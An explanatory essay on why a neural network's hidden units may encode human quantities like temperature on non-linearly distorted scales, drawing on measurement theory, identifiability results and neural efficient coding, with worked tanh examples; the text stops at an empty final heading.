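# Non-linear distortion of learned concepts: why a neural network's internal scale need not match human units

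## Hidden units, measurement scales and the temperature example

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. Training changes these parameters in small steps until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Networks often learn to compute familiar quantities, even when nobody supplied those quantities during training. For example, a network that predicts a town's electricity use may, at an intermediate step, compute something very like the outdoor temperature. But that number can rise steeply over one range of temperatures and barely change over another, so that no change of unit and zero point will convert it to Celsius. Interpreting the network's internal numbers therefore requires working out their scale as well as their meaning.

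### From inputs to activations

Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, writes the basic form of such a network in one line. The input x is a list of numbers, and it passes through a series of layers. Layer number l turns the list it receives, a^(l−1), into a new list:

a^(l) = σ(W a^(l−1) + b)

Here W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants, and σ is a fixed non-linear function that acts on each entry separately. Common choices for σ are tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, which maps any number into the range between −1 and 1, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without σ, the stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum plus a constant.

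A hidden unit, often called a neuron in the literature, is one position in one of the network's inner layers. It takes a weighted sum of the values from the previous layer, adds a constant and applies σ. The sum can include every unit in the previous layer, and each of those units can depend on every unit in the layer before it, so the hidden unit may depend on the original input in a very complicated way. It is easier to treat the unit as a function f(x) that gives one number, called its activation, for each input x. The activations of a whole layer form a list, which one can picture as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units.

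Some networks are designed with a narrow inner layer. An autoencoder, for instance, learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a few units, whose activations must hold all the information that the output depends on. The activations of such a layer make up the network's latent space. Patel and Wetzel explain in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients* (2025) that meaningful concepts can form in latent spaces without any labelled answers in the training data, which is why these spaces interest scientists.

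Now for the human side. Call g(x) the human quantity: something that people define and measure in a unit, such as the temperature in degrees Celsius at the place and time that x describes. When does a hidden unit encode g? Wetzel asks for two things. One must be able to reconstruct g(x) faithfully from f(x), so that f has lost nothing about g. And one must be able to reconstruct f(x) from g(x), so that f contains nothing else. Together these conditions amount to the existence of an invertible function φ with

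f(x) = φ(g(x)).

This φ is the distortion. It turns the human quantity into the stored value.

Under this definition, a ReLU unit that outputs zero for everything below 20 °C does not encode temperature, because a hard frost and a mild spring morning give the same activation. A unit whose activation changes with humidity at a constant temperature does not encode it either. If φ is continuous, it can be invertible only if it is monotone, which means that it always rises or always falls. Such a φ either preserves the order of temperatures or exactly reverses it, but may change the distances between them.

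### What a change of scale preserves

The vocabulary for this comes from psychology. Stevens wrote *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) in response to a British committee that had debated for seven years whether anyone can measure a sensation such as loudness. He proposed sorting scales by the changes one can make to all their numbers without spoiling the scale. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) gives the modern name for these changes, admissible or permissible transformations. Narens (1981) states exactly which ones belong to each type of scale.

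Any strictly increasing function can be applied to the values on an ordinal scale, because it preserves their order. The usual example is the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which runs from 1 to 10. If every number on it were squared, harder minerals would still have higher numbers than softer ones, and the median of a set of minerals would still fall on the same mineral. The mean would shift relative to the minerals, because it depends on the sizes of the gaps between the numbers, which an ordinal scale does not define.

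An interval scale allows only changes of the form x′ = ax + b, with a positive. Celsius and Fahrenheit are two versions of one such scale, with °F = 9/5 × °C + 32. Equal gaps remain equal: 10, 20 and 30 °C become 50, 68 and 86 °F. Ratios do not survive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale does not correspond to an absence of temperature. (In Fahrenheit the same two objects stand at 140 and 86.)

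A ratio scale has a fixed zero, so it can be rescaled only by multiplying by a positive constant, as when inches are converted to centimetres. Mass, length and temperature in kelvin are all measured on ratio scales.

A change of the form a·g + b is called affine. For hidden units it makes sense to let a be negative too, since an activation may fall rather than rise with temperature. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit or kelvin is affine, but converting kelvin to inverse temperature (one divided by the temperature in kelvin) is not. Physicists often use inverse temperature because it appears in many formulas of statistical mechanics. Going from 0 to 10 °C lowers it by about 0.129 thousandths, while going from 30 to 40 °C lowers it by about 0.105 thousandths. The conversion loses no information and exactly reverses the order, but it turns equal steps in temperature into unequal ones.

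Some everyday scales are far more non-linear than this. The decibel scale is logarithmic, so an increase of ten decibels always means ten times the power. The pH scale is also logarithmic, and a drop of one unit means roughly ten times the concentration of hydrogen ions. Stevens allowed such logarithms only for quantities that already have a ratio scale, and he later added logarithmic interval scales to his classification as a separate type.

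The choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit is a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* treat it as beyond dispute that this choice rests on human consensus and not on facts about nature. Making the Celsius scale linear, however, took some work. Stevens notes that equal steps on a classic thermometer represent equal volumes of expansion. But mercury and alcohol do not expand in proportion to each other, so two thermometers that agree at two fixed points can disagree in between. Thermodynamics eventually provided a scale that does not depend on the liquid. This involved more than choosing a unit because, as Narens remarks, assuming that a variable has an interval scale implicitly means making empirical assumptions about it.

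Distortion is a relation between two scales, so one has to name the human scale before asking whether a hidden unit is distorted. For example, a unit whose activation is proportional to hydrogen ion concentration is linear in concentration but strongly non-linear in pH, since pH values of 5, 6 and 7 correspond to about 10, 1 and 0.1 micromoles per litre. The choice of scale matters less for temperature, because Celsius, Fahrenheit and kelvin are affine transformations of one another, so a unit that is non-linear in one is non-linear in all three.

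### A thermometer with a bend

Patel and Wetzel argue that a network may need some concept g for its task without storing g in the format that people use, and that it is more likely to store a highly non-linear transformation of g. In a later version of their paper, they give the example that there is no reason for a network that learns temperature to represent it in Celsius or Fahrenheit, or on a linear scale at all.

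Even if a network has no reason to use a straight scale, it doesn't follow that it will probably use a strongly bent one. Supporting that stronger claim requires either an account of what bends the scale or measurements on actual networks. Patel and Wetzel mention earlier studies that extracted formulas from networks in which the concept was stored linearly or had some other convenient property, though they describe such cases as rare.

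"Reason" here does not imply deliberation. Stevens determined a scale's type by asking how one can transform its values and "still have it serve all the functions previously fulfilled". The same question applies to a hidden unit, whose activation has the single function of feeding the layers after it. If those layers can produce equally good outputs from a non-linearly distorted version of the activation, nothing in the task favours the linear version.

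A made-up example will make the bend easier to handle. Let T be the temperature in degrees Celsius, and let a hidden unit compute

u = tanh((T − 20)/15).

This is about the simplest hidden unit there could be. In terms of the layer formula, it receives T as its only input, with a weight of 1/15, a constant of −4/3 and tanh as σ. The human quantity is g = T and the distortion is φ(g) = tanh((g − 20)/15). Five temperatures, ten degrees apart, look like this on four scales:

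| Celsius | Fahrenheit | 1000 ÷ kelvin | Activation u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 3.661 | −0.870 |
| 10 | 50 | 3.532 | −0.583 |
| 20 | 68 | 3.411 | 0 |
| 30 | 86 | 3.299 | 0.583 |
| 40 | 104 | 3.193 | 0.870 |

Each 10 °C step is 18 degrees in Fahrenheit. The activation rises by 0.583 over each of the two steps next to 20 °C, about twice the 0.287 it rises over each of the two outer steps. The contrast is sharper for a single degree, which adds about 0.067 to the activation at 20 °C and about a quarter of that at 0 or 40 °C.

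Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not remove the bend. In Fahrenheit, the same hidden unit is u = tanh((°F − 68)/27), which has different constants but the same bend. If someone treats the hidden unit as an ordinary thermometer, marking its activations at 0 and 40 °C and dividing the space between them evenly, it will show about 33.4 °C at a true temperature of 30 °C and about 6.6 °C at 10 °C. It will be right at 20 °C, but only because the example is symmetric about that point.

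The unit still satisfies both of Wetzel's conditions. Its activation u depends only on temperature, and the formula T = 20 + 15 artanh(u), where artanh is the inverse of tanh, recovers the temperature exactly. The only difficulty in reading the temperature from the unit is knowing this formula.

### Bent, spread out, or about something else

When a hidden unit's activations do not match a human quantity, the unit's scale may be non-linear. Two other explanations are easy to confuse with this one but call for different remedies.

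The quantity may be spread over several units. Suppose one unit computes T + H and another T − H, where T is the temperature and H is the humidity in a suitable unit. Neither encodes temperature alone, since each also varies with humidity, but half their sum is exactly T. There is no non-linear distortion to correct here. Patel and Wetzel designed their framework to interpret any single unit, and in this case no single unit encodes the temperature. This kind of spreading seems to be common. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, notes that some individual units do seem to encode specific concepts, while many others have no clear mapping to anything a person would recognise. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a count for GPT-2, OpenAI's early language model. A later model, GPT-4, wrote short explanations of what GPT-2's units respond to, and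 these captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 units, or less than 2%. Some of that failure may lie with the explanations rather than the units.

Or the network may have learned a different quantity altogether. The same post has a neat arithmetical case. A natural way for a small network to multiply two numbers x and y is to use the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

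and to approximate each square with a few ReLU units. Someone who inspects those units while looking for x or for y will find that they respond to both, and may conclude that they are a jumble. In fact they respond quite cleanly to the sum and the difference, which are perfectly good quantities, just not the ones the inspector had in mind.

A reader's comment under the post gives an example closer to temperature. A hypothetical network monitors a physical system and has an internal direction (a particular weighted combination of activations) that tracks the system's entropy. A researcher who knows little thermodynamics sees the value rise as the system gets warmer and takes the direction for an imperfect temperature detector, because the value sometimes also rises when two separate pockets of gas mix.

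A criterion from the philosopher Brian Ellis distinguishes a thermometer with a distorted scale from an entropy meter. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, different procedures measure the same quantity when they always put the measured objects in the same order. The unit u meets this criterion against any good thermometer, because tanh is always increasing. The entropy meter does not, because it gives different values for mixed and unmixed gases at the same temperature, which no function φ of temperature alone can do.

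The test's result, however, depends on the cases in the data set. If the data set contains only a sealed, well-mixed gas that warms and cools at constant volume, entropy rises whenever temperature does, and the entropy meter will look exactly like a thermometer with a non-linear scale. Telling the two apart requires at least one example in which gases mix.

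## Why training leaves the scale open

Training reduces an error called the loss, which usually depends only on the network's outputs. A hidden unit influences the loss only through later layers, so if those layers completely undo a distortion, the distortion does not affect the loss.

### Compensation by later layers

Suppose the early layers of a network compute a human quantity g(x) and the later layers apply some function h to it. The output is h(g(x)). Now build a second network whose early layers compute φ(g(x)), where φ is any invertible function. Let its later layers apply h∘φ⁻¹, which means undoing φ first and then applying h. The second network's output is

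h(φ⁻¹(φ(g(x)))) = h(g(x)).

The two networks give the same output for every input, including inputs that never occur in training. They therefore have the same training loss and the same error on any test data, so collecting more examples will not help to choose between them.

Take the network that predicts a town's electricity use. Suppose people heat their homes in cold weather and cool them in hot weather, so that demand in megawatts is D = 40 + 0.05(T − 20)². One network stores T and applies this formula. Another stores the running example, u = tanh((T − 20)/15), and its later layers compute

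D = 40 + 11.25 artanh(u)²,

which is the same formula with 15 artanh(u) in place of T − 20. A third network stores v = ((T − 20)/15)³. This bends the scale the other way, crowding the temperatures near 20 °C together and spreading out the extremes. The formula for its later layers is D = 40 + 11.25 |v|^(2/3).

| Stored T | Stored u | Stored v | Predicted demand (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.870 | −2.370 | 60 |
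| 10 | −0.583 | −0.296 | 45 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 30 | 0.583 | 0.296 | 45 |
| 40 | 0.870 | 2.370 | 60 |

The second network's later layers can compute D directly from u without ever reconstructing the temperature in degrees. It's quite possible that no unit in the network holds an undistorted version of T. If several later units use u for different purposes, each has to include its own correction.

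This argument removes the most obvious reason for expecting the internal scale to be Celsius, but it doesn't determine which of the three networks a training run will produce. It assumes that the later layers can compute h∘φ⁻¹ and that the loss depends only on the outputs. In several ordinary situations, one of these assumptions is false.

### When the loss does constrain the scale

Training most clearly fixes the scale when the unit is itself the network's output. If the training data are thermometer readings in degrees Celsius and the loss is squared error, u does badly. At 30 °C it gives 0.583, a squared error of about 865, and there is no later layer to convert its output to degrees. The scale comes from the labels, so readings in Fahrenheit would produce a Fahrenheit unit. A loss that rewarded only the correct ranking of days from coldest to warmest would fix the order of the unit's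 values but not their spacing.

Next, suppose that only a linear readout follows the unit, so that the output is w·f(x) + c. The readout can rescale and shift f(x) but cannot straighten a curve, so f must be affine in the target, whether that is T or something else. For example, the saturation vapour pressure of water is about 0.6 kilopascals at 0 °C, 2.3 at 20 °C and 7.4 at 40 °C. If the target is vapour pressure, the unit's activation must change about three times as much over the second 20 degrees as over the first. Its scale is no longer open, but it is still strongly curved relative to Celsius. If the target is the electricity demand above, the activation must be an affine function of (T − 20)², so it is the same at 10 and 30 °C and does not encode temperature.

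Most networks have many units in front of the readout and often several outputs. Chen, Horwood and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations*, work out how much this determines. Their network has a shared layer of d activations, f(x), and a separate linear readout for each of several prediction tasks. Put the readout weights for d of the tasks into a square table W, one row per task. If a second network with activations f′(x) and weights W′ makes the same predictions on all of them, then

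W f(x) = W′ f′(x), and therefore f(x) = W⁻¹W′ f′(x).

The second step requires W to be invertible, which it is if the tasks are linearly independent, meaning that no task's list of weights is a weighted sum of the others'. The theorem also requires the activations to span all d dimensions, which makes the map between the two networks invertible. Under these conditions, the activations of any two networks that fit the tasks equally well differ only by an invertible linear map, so any bend in one also appears in a linear map of the other.

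The shared scale may still not be linear in human units. Chen and colleagues conclude that it is linear by assuming that each target is a weighted sum of the true underlying quantities. In the vapour pressure case, this assumption holds if the underlying quantity is vapour pressure, but not if it is temperature.

They also tried the method on data where nobody knows the underlying quantities, training networks to predict 80 properties of 21,263 superconductors from their chemical formulas. After the best linear alignment, the activations from five separate training runs had an average correlation of 0.99 when the shared layer had 5 units, 0.93 when it had 20, and 0.52 when it had 80. They suggest that the 80 properties amount to no more than 10 to 20 independent tasks, so the readouts leave some dimensions of a wide layer unconstrained.

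The linear readout is thus an exception, but only for the layer directly before the output, since earlier layers have non-linear layers after them. Chen and colleagues mention earlier work that reached a similar conclusion about classifiers, again for the last hidden layer. Even in that layer, a readout of temperature constrains a combination of units and not necessarily each unit. For example, the sum of tanh((T − 10)/15) and tanh((T − 30)/15) rises by 0.68, 0.87, 0.87 and 0.68 over the four ten-degree steps from 0 to 40 °C. These increases are much more even than the 0.29, 0.58, 0.58 and 0.29 of u, although both units in the sum are as non-linear as u.

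Small later layers are an intermediate case. Suppose the rest of the network has to turn u back into degrees. A single straight line, like the even marking of the thermometer earlier, is wrong by up to 3.4 °C. Three ReLU units can produce a line with two corners, and if the corners lie at 10 and 30 °C, the largest error drops to about 1.2 °C. More units reduce it further. So a bend does increase the error here when the network has little capacity after the unit, but the error depends on how hard it is to compute the output from the activation, and this need not favour Celsius. If the target were the share of people outdoors without a coat, which presumably follows an S-shaped curve, u might be a more convenient starting point than T.

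Exact compensation also requires exact arithmetic. If rounding or random noise shifts u by 0.01, the recovered temperature is off by about 0.15 °C near 20 °C, but by about 0.6 °C near 40 °C, where the curve is flatter. When activations are noisy, different distortions lose different amounts of information, and how much they lose can depend on which temperatures occur often.

Many training procedures add a penalty on large weights, typically a small multiple of the sum of their squares. Two networks with identical outputs can then have different losses. For example, a chain of two linear steps can pass T through unchanged with weights of 1 and 1, where the sum of squares is 2, or with weights of 1/15 and 15, where it is just over 225. The penalty therefore differs even among affine rescalings, which are harmless in every other respect. It is also higher for distortions that take large weights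 to undo, as artanh does near the ends of its range. The penalty would favor Celsius only if that scale happened to give the smallest sum of squared weights over the whole path from input to output.

A different kind of exception arises when the loss applies directly to the activations. The triplet loss is the standard example. Each training item has an anchor, an input that counts as similar to it and one that counts as dissimilar. The loss is positive unless the anchor's activation is closer to that of the similar input by some margin. Suppose the anchor is a day at 30 °C, the similar input a day at 20 °C and the dissimilar input a day at 45 °C. On the Celsius scale the distances are 10 and 15 degrees, so the similar day is closer, as it should be. On the scale of u they are 0.58 and 0.35, so the dissimilar day is closer, and no later layer can correct this because none lies between the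 activations and the loss.

If such comparisons covered every triple of temperatures and a single unit satisfied them all, that unit would have to map midpoints to midpoints. Only affine distortions would then be possible, as on an interval scale. The loss would still not determine which of these scales the unit uses, because negating every activation or adding a constant to all of them leaves the distances unchanged. In practice, the labels often record only whether two inputs belong to the same class, which constrains spacing much less.

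### Identifiability

These cases concern particular losses and architectures. Statisticians have asked more generally what one can learn about hidden variables from the data those variables generate, whatever the method.

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives the standard definition of identifiability. Each setting of a statistical model's parameters implies a probability distribution over possible observations. The model is identifiable if two different settings never imply the same distribution. Identifiability is a property of the model, so neither a better training algorithm nor unlimited data can make up for its absence.

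If a coin model's only parameter is the probability of heads, enough tosses will reveal it, so the model is identifiable. A computer could also simulate the coin by drawing a hidden number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and printing "heads" if the number is positive. The chance of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives 69% heads, and so does a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20. The printed results therefore don't reveal the unit in which the computer measures its hidden number.

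Full identifiability is often unattainable, so researchers settle for identifiability up to a stated class of changes. If a hidden temperature were identifiable up to affine changes, the data would leave only its zero point and unit undetermined, as in the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

The theory most relevant here is non-linear independent component analysis. It assumes that hidden variables s₁, …, sₙ are statistically independent, and that an unknown smooth and invertible function F turns them into the observations, x = F(s₁, …, sₙ). The aim is to recover the hidden variables from x alone. A few lines suffice to show that their scales are out of reach:

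1. Choose any invertible functions φ₁, …, φₙ and define new hidden variables sᵢ′ = φᵢ(sᵢ).
2. The new variables are still independent, since each is a function of one old variable and nothing else.
3. Define a new function F′(s₁′, …, sₙ′) = F(φ₁⁻¹(s₁′), …, φₙ⁻¹(sₙ′)).
4. Then F′(s′) = F(s) = x for every observation.

Both descriptions assume independent variables and generate the same data. If one hidden variable is temperature in Celsius, nothing in x distinguishes it from u. Replacing each variable with an invertible function of itself is called element-wise reparametrisation. The compensation argument applies here too, with F in the place of the later layers. Hyvärinen and colleagues compare this with the linear theory, where F is a weighted sum and the data determine each variable up to a multiplying factor. In the non-linear theory, a monotone function replaces that factor, and they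 call this freedom fundamental.

One way to settle the scale is to require each hidden variable to follow a bell curve, as many generative networks do. Only one increasing function φ then qualifies. But the resulting scale is whichever one gives the recorded temperatures a bell curve, so two towns with different climates would get different scales.

A network can produce realistic data even when training leaves its internal scale open. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Moran and Aragam (2026) distinguish generation, which requires only the right distribution over observations, from understanding, which requires the right hidden variables. Generation has advanced a long way without an understanding of the underlying models, and they take this as a sign that generation is easier. They see restricting the form of the model and obtaining richer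 data from several environments as the two routes to understanding. Most identifiability theorems follow one of these routes.

### Separating variables without straightening them

A more basic problem for the theorems than scale is that independence is not enough to tell temperature and humidity apart. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe a construction that Darmois published in 1952. It replaces each day's humidity with its percentile among all days with the same temperature. This percentile is spread evenly from 0 to 100 whatever the temperature, so it is independent of temperature. The construction works equally well starting from an arbitrary mixture, such as temperature plus humidity, paired with the percentile of humidity among days with the same value of that mixture. These two numbers are also independent and together determine the day's temperature and humidity, so independence alone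 gives no reason to prefer temperature to the mixture as a hidden variable.

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2020) solves this problem with an additional observed variable. It uses variational autoencoders, a kind of autoencoder that treats its hidden variables as random and can generate new data from them. The original variational autoencoder assumes one fixed distribution for the hidden variables, and the paper proves that any fixed distribution leaves the model unidentifiable. For example, if the distribution is a round bell curve in two dimensions, rotating the hidden variables changes their values but not their distribution, and the decoder can undo the rotation.

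Their remedy is to let the distribution depend on a side variable that the researcher also observes, such as the month. Within a month the hidden variables are independent, and the month changes their distributions. Each hidden variable zᵢ enters through one or more functions qᵢ(zᵢ), called sufficient statistics. For a bell curve with a changing mean and a changing width, these are z and z². With n hidden variables and k statistics for each, the first theorem needs nk + 1 values of the side variable at which the distributions differ sufficiently. Two variables with bell curves would need five suitable months. In the simplest case, k = 1, the true variables z* and the learned variables z then satisfy

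(q₁*(z₁*), …, qₙ*(zₙ*)) = A (q₁(z₁), …, qₙ(zₙ)) + c,

where A is an invertible table of numbers and c a list of constants. The learned variables match the true ones up to a linear mixture and a curve for each variable. Two further theorems reduce A to a reordering, provided that each variable has at least two statistics or that its single statistic is not monotone, together with some smoothness conditions. A bell curve whose mean changes while its width stays the same is an exception, and there the mixture remains.

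The month thus separates temperature from humidity but leaves each with its own curve. Khemakhem and colleagues remark that this last freedom "may be inconsequential in many applications". It is inconsequential in one of their own tests, where they use the method on brain scans to infer which regions influence which others. The inference relies on checking whether pairs of variables are independent, and an invertible change to either variable cannot affect the result. But the curve is a problem for someone who wants to read degrees from a hidden unit, or to know whether a rise of 0.1 means the same amount of warming everywhere on the scale.

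A stronger assumption would rule out a curved scale. Suppose that temperatures within each month follow a bell curve in Celsius, that both the mean and the width vary, and that the model also uses bell curves. Once the mixture is gone, z* and its square must both be weighted sums of z, z² and a constant. If z* contained a z² term, its square would contain z⁴, which no such sum includes. So z* = a·z + b, and the scale is affine. This result depends entirely on the assumed shape of the distributions. Actual monthly temperatures are often skewed, and Celsius need not be the scale on which they look most regular.

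Dependence between successive observations can also help recover hidden variables. According to Hyvärinen and colleagues, if each variable depends richly enough on its own past, one can recover it up to a monotone function. Methods that rely on changes in variance between known stretches of time can lose even the order of values, and the simplest of them recover only the square of each variable. A hidden temperature measured as a deviation from 20 °C would then give the same value at 10 and at 30 °C.

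*Causal Representation Learning Made Identifiable by Grouping of Observational Variables* (Morioka and Hyvärinen, 2024) proves that hidden variables can be recovered without using side variables or time, up to reordering and an invertible function for each variable. The theorem assumes that the researcher knows which measurements belong together, for example because they come from the same weather station. Each group must depend only on its own hidden variables, and the causal links between groups must be varied and asymmetric enough to tell those variables apart. The hidden variables no longer need to be independent. Because each variable has its own function, an activation of 0.5 can stand for one temperature at one station and a different temperature at another.

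A more recent group of results replaces assumptions about probability with assumptions about mechanism. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) defines a concept by its effect on the observations. At every point, a small change in one hidden variable must move the observation at right angles to the effect of any other. The paper proves that this requirement, with some further conditions, separates the hidden variables without labels, even when they are statistically dependent. One condition rules out some rival coordinates because it favours those in which every combination of values can occur. For example, a ball's position on a field can be given by two distances along the sides or by a distance and an angle from the centre, and both pairs satisfy the right-angle rule. On a rectangular field, the largest distances from the centre occur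 only towards the corners, so the condition selects the distances along the sides.

They present the result as a challenge to the belief that variables cannot be separated without labels. The result still identifies the variables only up to reordering and element-wise reparametrisation, which they accept because, they argue, no coordinate system is canonical. The chain rule shows why their assumption cannot rule out such reparametrisation. Replacing zᵢ by φ(zᵢ) divides the effect of a small change in that variable by the slope of φ. This changes the effect's length but keeps it along the same line, so effects that were at right angles remain at right angles.

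Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, study a family of such conditions. The strictest requires different factors to affect separate parts of the observation, such as separate sets of pixels in an image. A change of scale does not violate this condition, because a pixel that does not respond to a factor will not respond to it on a different scale either. Since they allow a factor to have several dimensions, their theorems determine each factor only up to an invertible function that can mix its dimensions. If one factor is the position of an object in an image, a network may store any invertible mixture of its horizontal and vertical coordinates. For a factor with a single dimension, such as temperature, the network may store any invertible function of it.

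### Assumptions that fix less, and one that fixes more

Barin-Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2023), in *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors*, ask what can still be recovered about the hidden variables if F can be any smooth invertible function with a smooth inverse and the variables can be dependent. Their answer relies on sudden jumps in probability density. In a set of building records, for example, temperatures just above 10 °C might be far more common than those just below, with another jump at 25 °C, and both jumps might occur at every level of humidity. A smooth map with a smooth inverse can bend and stretch the data but cannot remove or create a jump. If every hidden variable has suitable jumps, they form a grid, and a learned representation whose jumps line up with its own axes must reproduce the grid's cells.

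The learned variable shows only whether each day's temperature was below 10 °C, between 10 and 25 °C or above 25 °C, and these cells may come out in reverse order. Within a cell, two days at 12 and 18 °C could change places, or their values could depend partly on humidity. Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite an earlier result that explains why so little can be recovered when the maps are this general. Even when the exact distribution of the hidden variables is known, points can slide along lines of equal density, which mixes the variables without altering the distribution. The jumps limit this mixing because points cannot slide across them.

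At the other extreme, the second half of the work by Chen and colleagues removes both the curve and the mixture. It starts from the shared layer with linear readouts, whose activations are already a linear mixture of the underlying quantities if the targets are weighted sums of them. To undo the mixture, they assume that each hidden variable is either a cause or a consequence of a task's target, and that these roles vary between tasks. For example, temperature might be a cause when the target is ice-cream sales and a consequence when the target is the strength of the sunshine. With enough such variation, the hidden variables can be identified up to their order and a scaling factor for each.

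In simulations with 20 hidden variables behind a random non-linear map, the recovered variables had an average correlation between 0.84 and 0.98 with the true ones, depending on the setting. For the superconductors, the only possible check is agreement between training runs. The average correlation between runs was 0.99 for 5 hidden variables and 0.97 for 10, but 0.46 for 40. Chen and colleagues' result leaves no unknown curve on each variable, which they count as an advance over Khemakhem's theorem. The curve is ruled out because the activations are linearly related to the hidden variables, so the changing causes only have to unmix them. If the same changes in cause and effect were observed through an unrestricted non-linear map, without linear readouts, every variable could still have a curve.

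## What gives the stored scale its shape

Later layers can compensate for almost any distortion, but a trained network still contains one particular curve. Its shape depends on the activation function σ and the weights that feed into it, how often each value occurs in the training data, how heavily the loss penalizes an error at each value, and when training stops. Much of the theory comes from neuroscience, because a nerve cell also must represent a wide range of stimuli with a limited range of responses.

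### The curves a unit can produce

The temperatures at which a tanh unit levels off depend on its weight and constant. The running example, u = tanh((T − 20)/15), has a weight of 1/15. With a weight of 1/150, still centred on 20 °C, the unit would use only the middle of the tanh curve between 0 and 40 °C. The outer ten-degree steps in that range would be about 1% smaller than the inner ones, so the output would be almost linear in degrees Celsius. With a weight of 1/3, more than 99% of the rise would fall between 10 and 30 °C, and the unit would behave almost like a switch. A tanh unit that starts training with a small weight is therefore nearly linear at first, and becomes clearly non-linear only if the weight grows.

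A ReLU unit is perfectly straight above its corner. If the training data contain no temperatures below 0 °C, the unit max(0, T) stores Celsius exactly. To get a curve, a network has to add up several such units with different corners. For example, the sum

0.130 + 0.0287 max(0, T) + 0.0296 max(0, T − 10) − 0.0296 max(0, T − 30)

equals u + 1 at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 °C and stays within 0.04 of it in between. Since the sum is positive over this range, a ReLU unit in the next layer passes it on unchanged. The activation function thus makes some curves cheaper than others, in units or in weights, but with enough units it rules out very few. The data and the training have to do most of the selecting.

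### A limited range for common and rare values

Let s be a quantity that occurs with frequency p(s), and let the activation φ(s) rise from 0 to 1 over the range of s. Suppose that a small random error n, of the same typical size at every s, is added to the activation, so that the next stage receives r = φ(s) + n. This causes an error of about n/φ′(s) in the quantity, where φ′ is the slope of φ, so precision is higher where the curve is steeper. Because φ can rise by only 1 in total, making it steeper at some values of s leaves less slope for the others.

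The best curve depends on the score used to compare curves. A common score is mutual information, the amount by which knowing r reduces uncertainty about s. It equals the entropy of r, a measure of how widely and evenly its values spread, minus the entropy of the noise. The noise is the same for every φ, so the best curve gives r the highest entropy. Within fixed limits, a uniform distribution has the highest entropy.

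Now take a narrow slice of the quantity, from s to s + ds. It contains a share p(s) ds of all cases and takes up φ′(s) ds of the range, so the activations in it have a density of p(s)/φ′(s). If the noise is small enough to ignore at this step, r is uniform when that density is 1 everywhere:

φ′(s) = p(s), and therefore φ(s) = the share of all cases below s.

This function is the cumulative distribution of s. An activation of 0.9 would belong to a day that is warmer than 90% of days.

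The running example is a scale of this kind. If u is shifted and halved to run from 0 to 1, it matches the cumulative distribution of temperature in a town where temperatures follow a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of about 13.6 °C. In that town, no other single curve would transmit more information about the temperature.

The idea that nerve cells work this way goes back to Laughlin (1981), *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity*, which studied cells that receive signals directly from the light receptors of the fly's compound eye. The cells' response to contrast approximately follows the cumulative distribution of contrasts in natural scenes. The formula is not specific to flies, so the same calculation applies to any unit with a bounded response and constant noise, though a given artificial network may not contain such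 units.

### Counting the size of errors

Mutual information takes no account of how far apart two confused values are. Mistaking 20 °C for 21 °C can count as much as mistaking it for 35 °C. Von der Twer and MacLeod (2001), in *Optimal nonlinear codes for the perception of natural colours*, object that this gives the wrong answer when the aim is to represent a quantity precisely, and they minimise the average squared error instead. If the noise has variance σₙ², that average is

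σₙ² ∫ p(s)/φ′(s)² ds.

At the best curve, moving a little slope from one value of s to another can bring no gain. This requires p(s)/φ′(s)³ to be the same everywhere, and so

φ′(s) ∝ p(s)^(1/3).

The cube root makes the scale much more even. A value eight times as common as another gets twice the slope, instead of the eight times it would get under the information score. More generally, minimising the nth power of the error makes the slope proportional to the (n + 1)th root of p. As n shrinks towards zero, the size of an error matters less, and the curve approaches the cumulative distribution again. In *Optimal Neural Tuning Curves for Arbitrary Stimulus Distributions*, Wang, Stocker and Lee derive the same family of curves for a nerve cell that fires spikes, in the limit of a long observation time.

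A curve's shape therefore isn't enough to identify the objective that produced it. The same curve, u, is best under squared error for a climate with a standard deviation of about 6.7 °C and under the information score for a climate with twice that spread. For colours, von der Twer and MacLeod compared measurements of natural surfaces with recordings from the visual system. Parvocellular cells, which carry most colour information, had response ranges roughly suited to precise representation, but magnocellular cells levelled off far too early for that. Von der Twer and MacLeod take this as support for the view that magnocellular cells mainly detect boundaries, for which exact contrast matters less.

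The curve also depends on the noise, even when the data and the objective stay the same. In a spiking cell, the noise grows with the firing rate, but the noise in the square root of the rate is roughly constant, so the rules above apply to the square root. Wang and colleagues therefore obtain a firing rate that is the square of a cumulative distribution, if the lowest rate is zero.

In a network trained on a task, errors may also matter more at some values than at others. If a squared error at s has weight c(s), the same argument gives φ′ ∝ (c·p)^(1/3). In the electricity network, demand is 40 + 0.05(T − 20)² megawatts. A small error in temperature hardly changes the predicted demand near 20 °C, but a one-degree error at 40 °C shifts it by about 2 megawatts. The weight c is therefore proportional to (T − 20)². If all temperatures are equally common, the best monotone curve has a slope proportional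 to |T − 20|^(2/3) and is flattest around 20 °C. Between 20 and 40 °C, the first ten degrees take up 31% of the curve's range and the second ten take up 69%, compared with 67% and 33% in u. The best curve for this task would therefore bend in the opposite direction from the one in the running example.

### The numbers from 1 to 1,000

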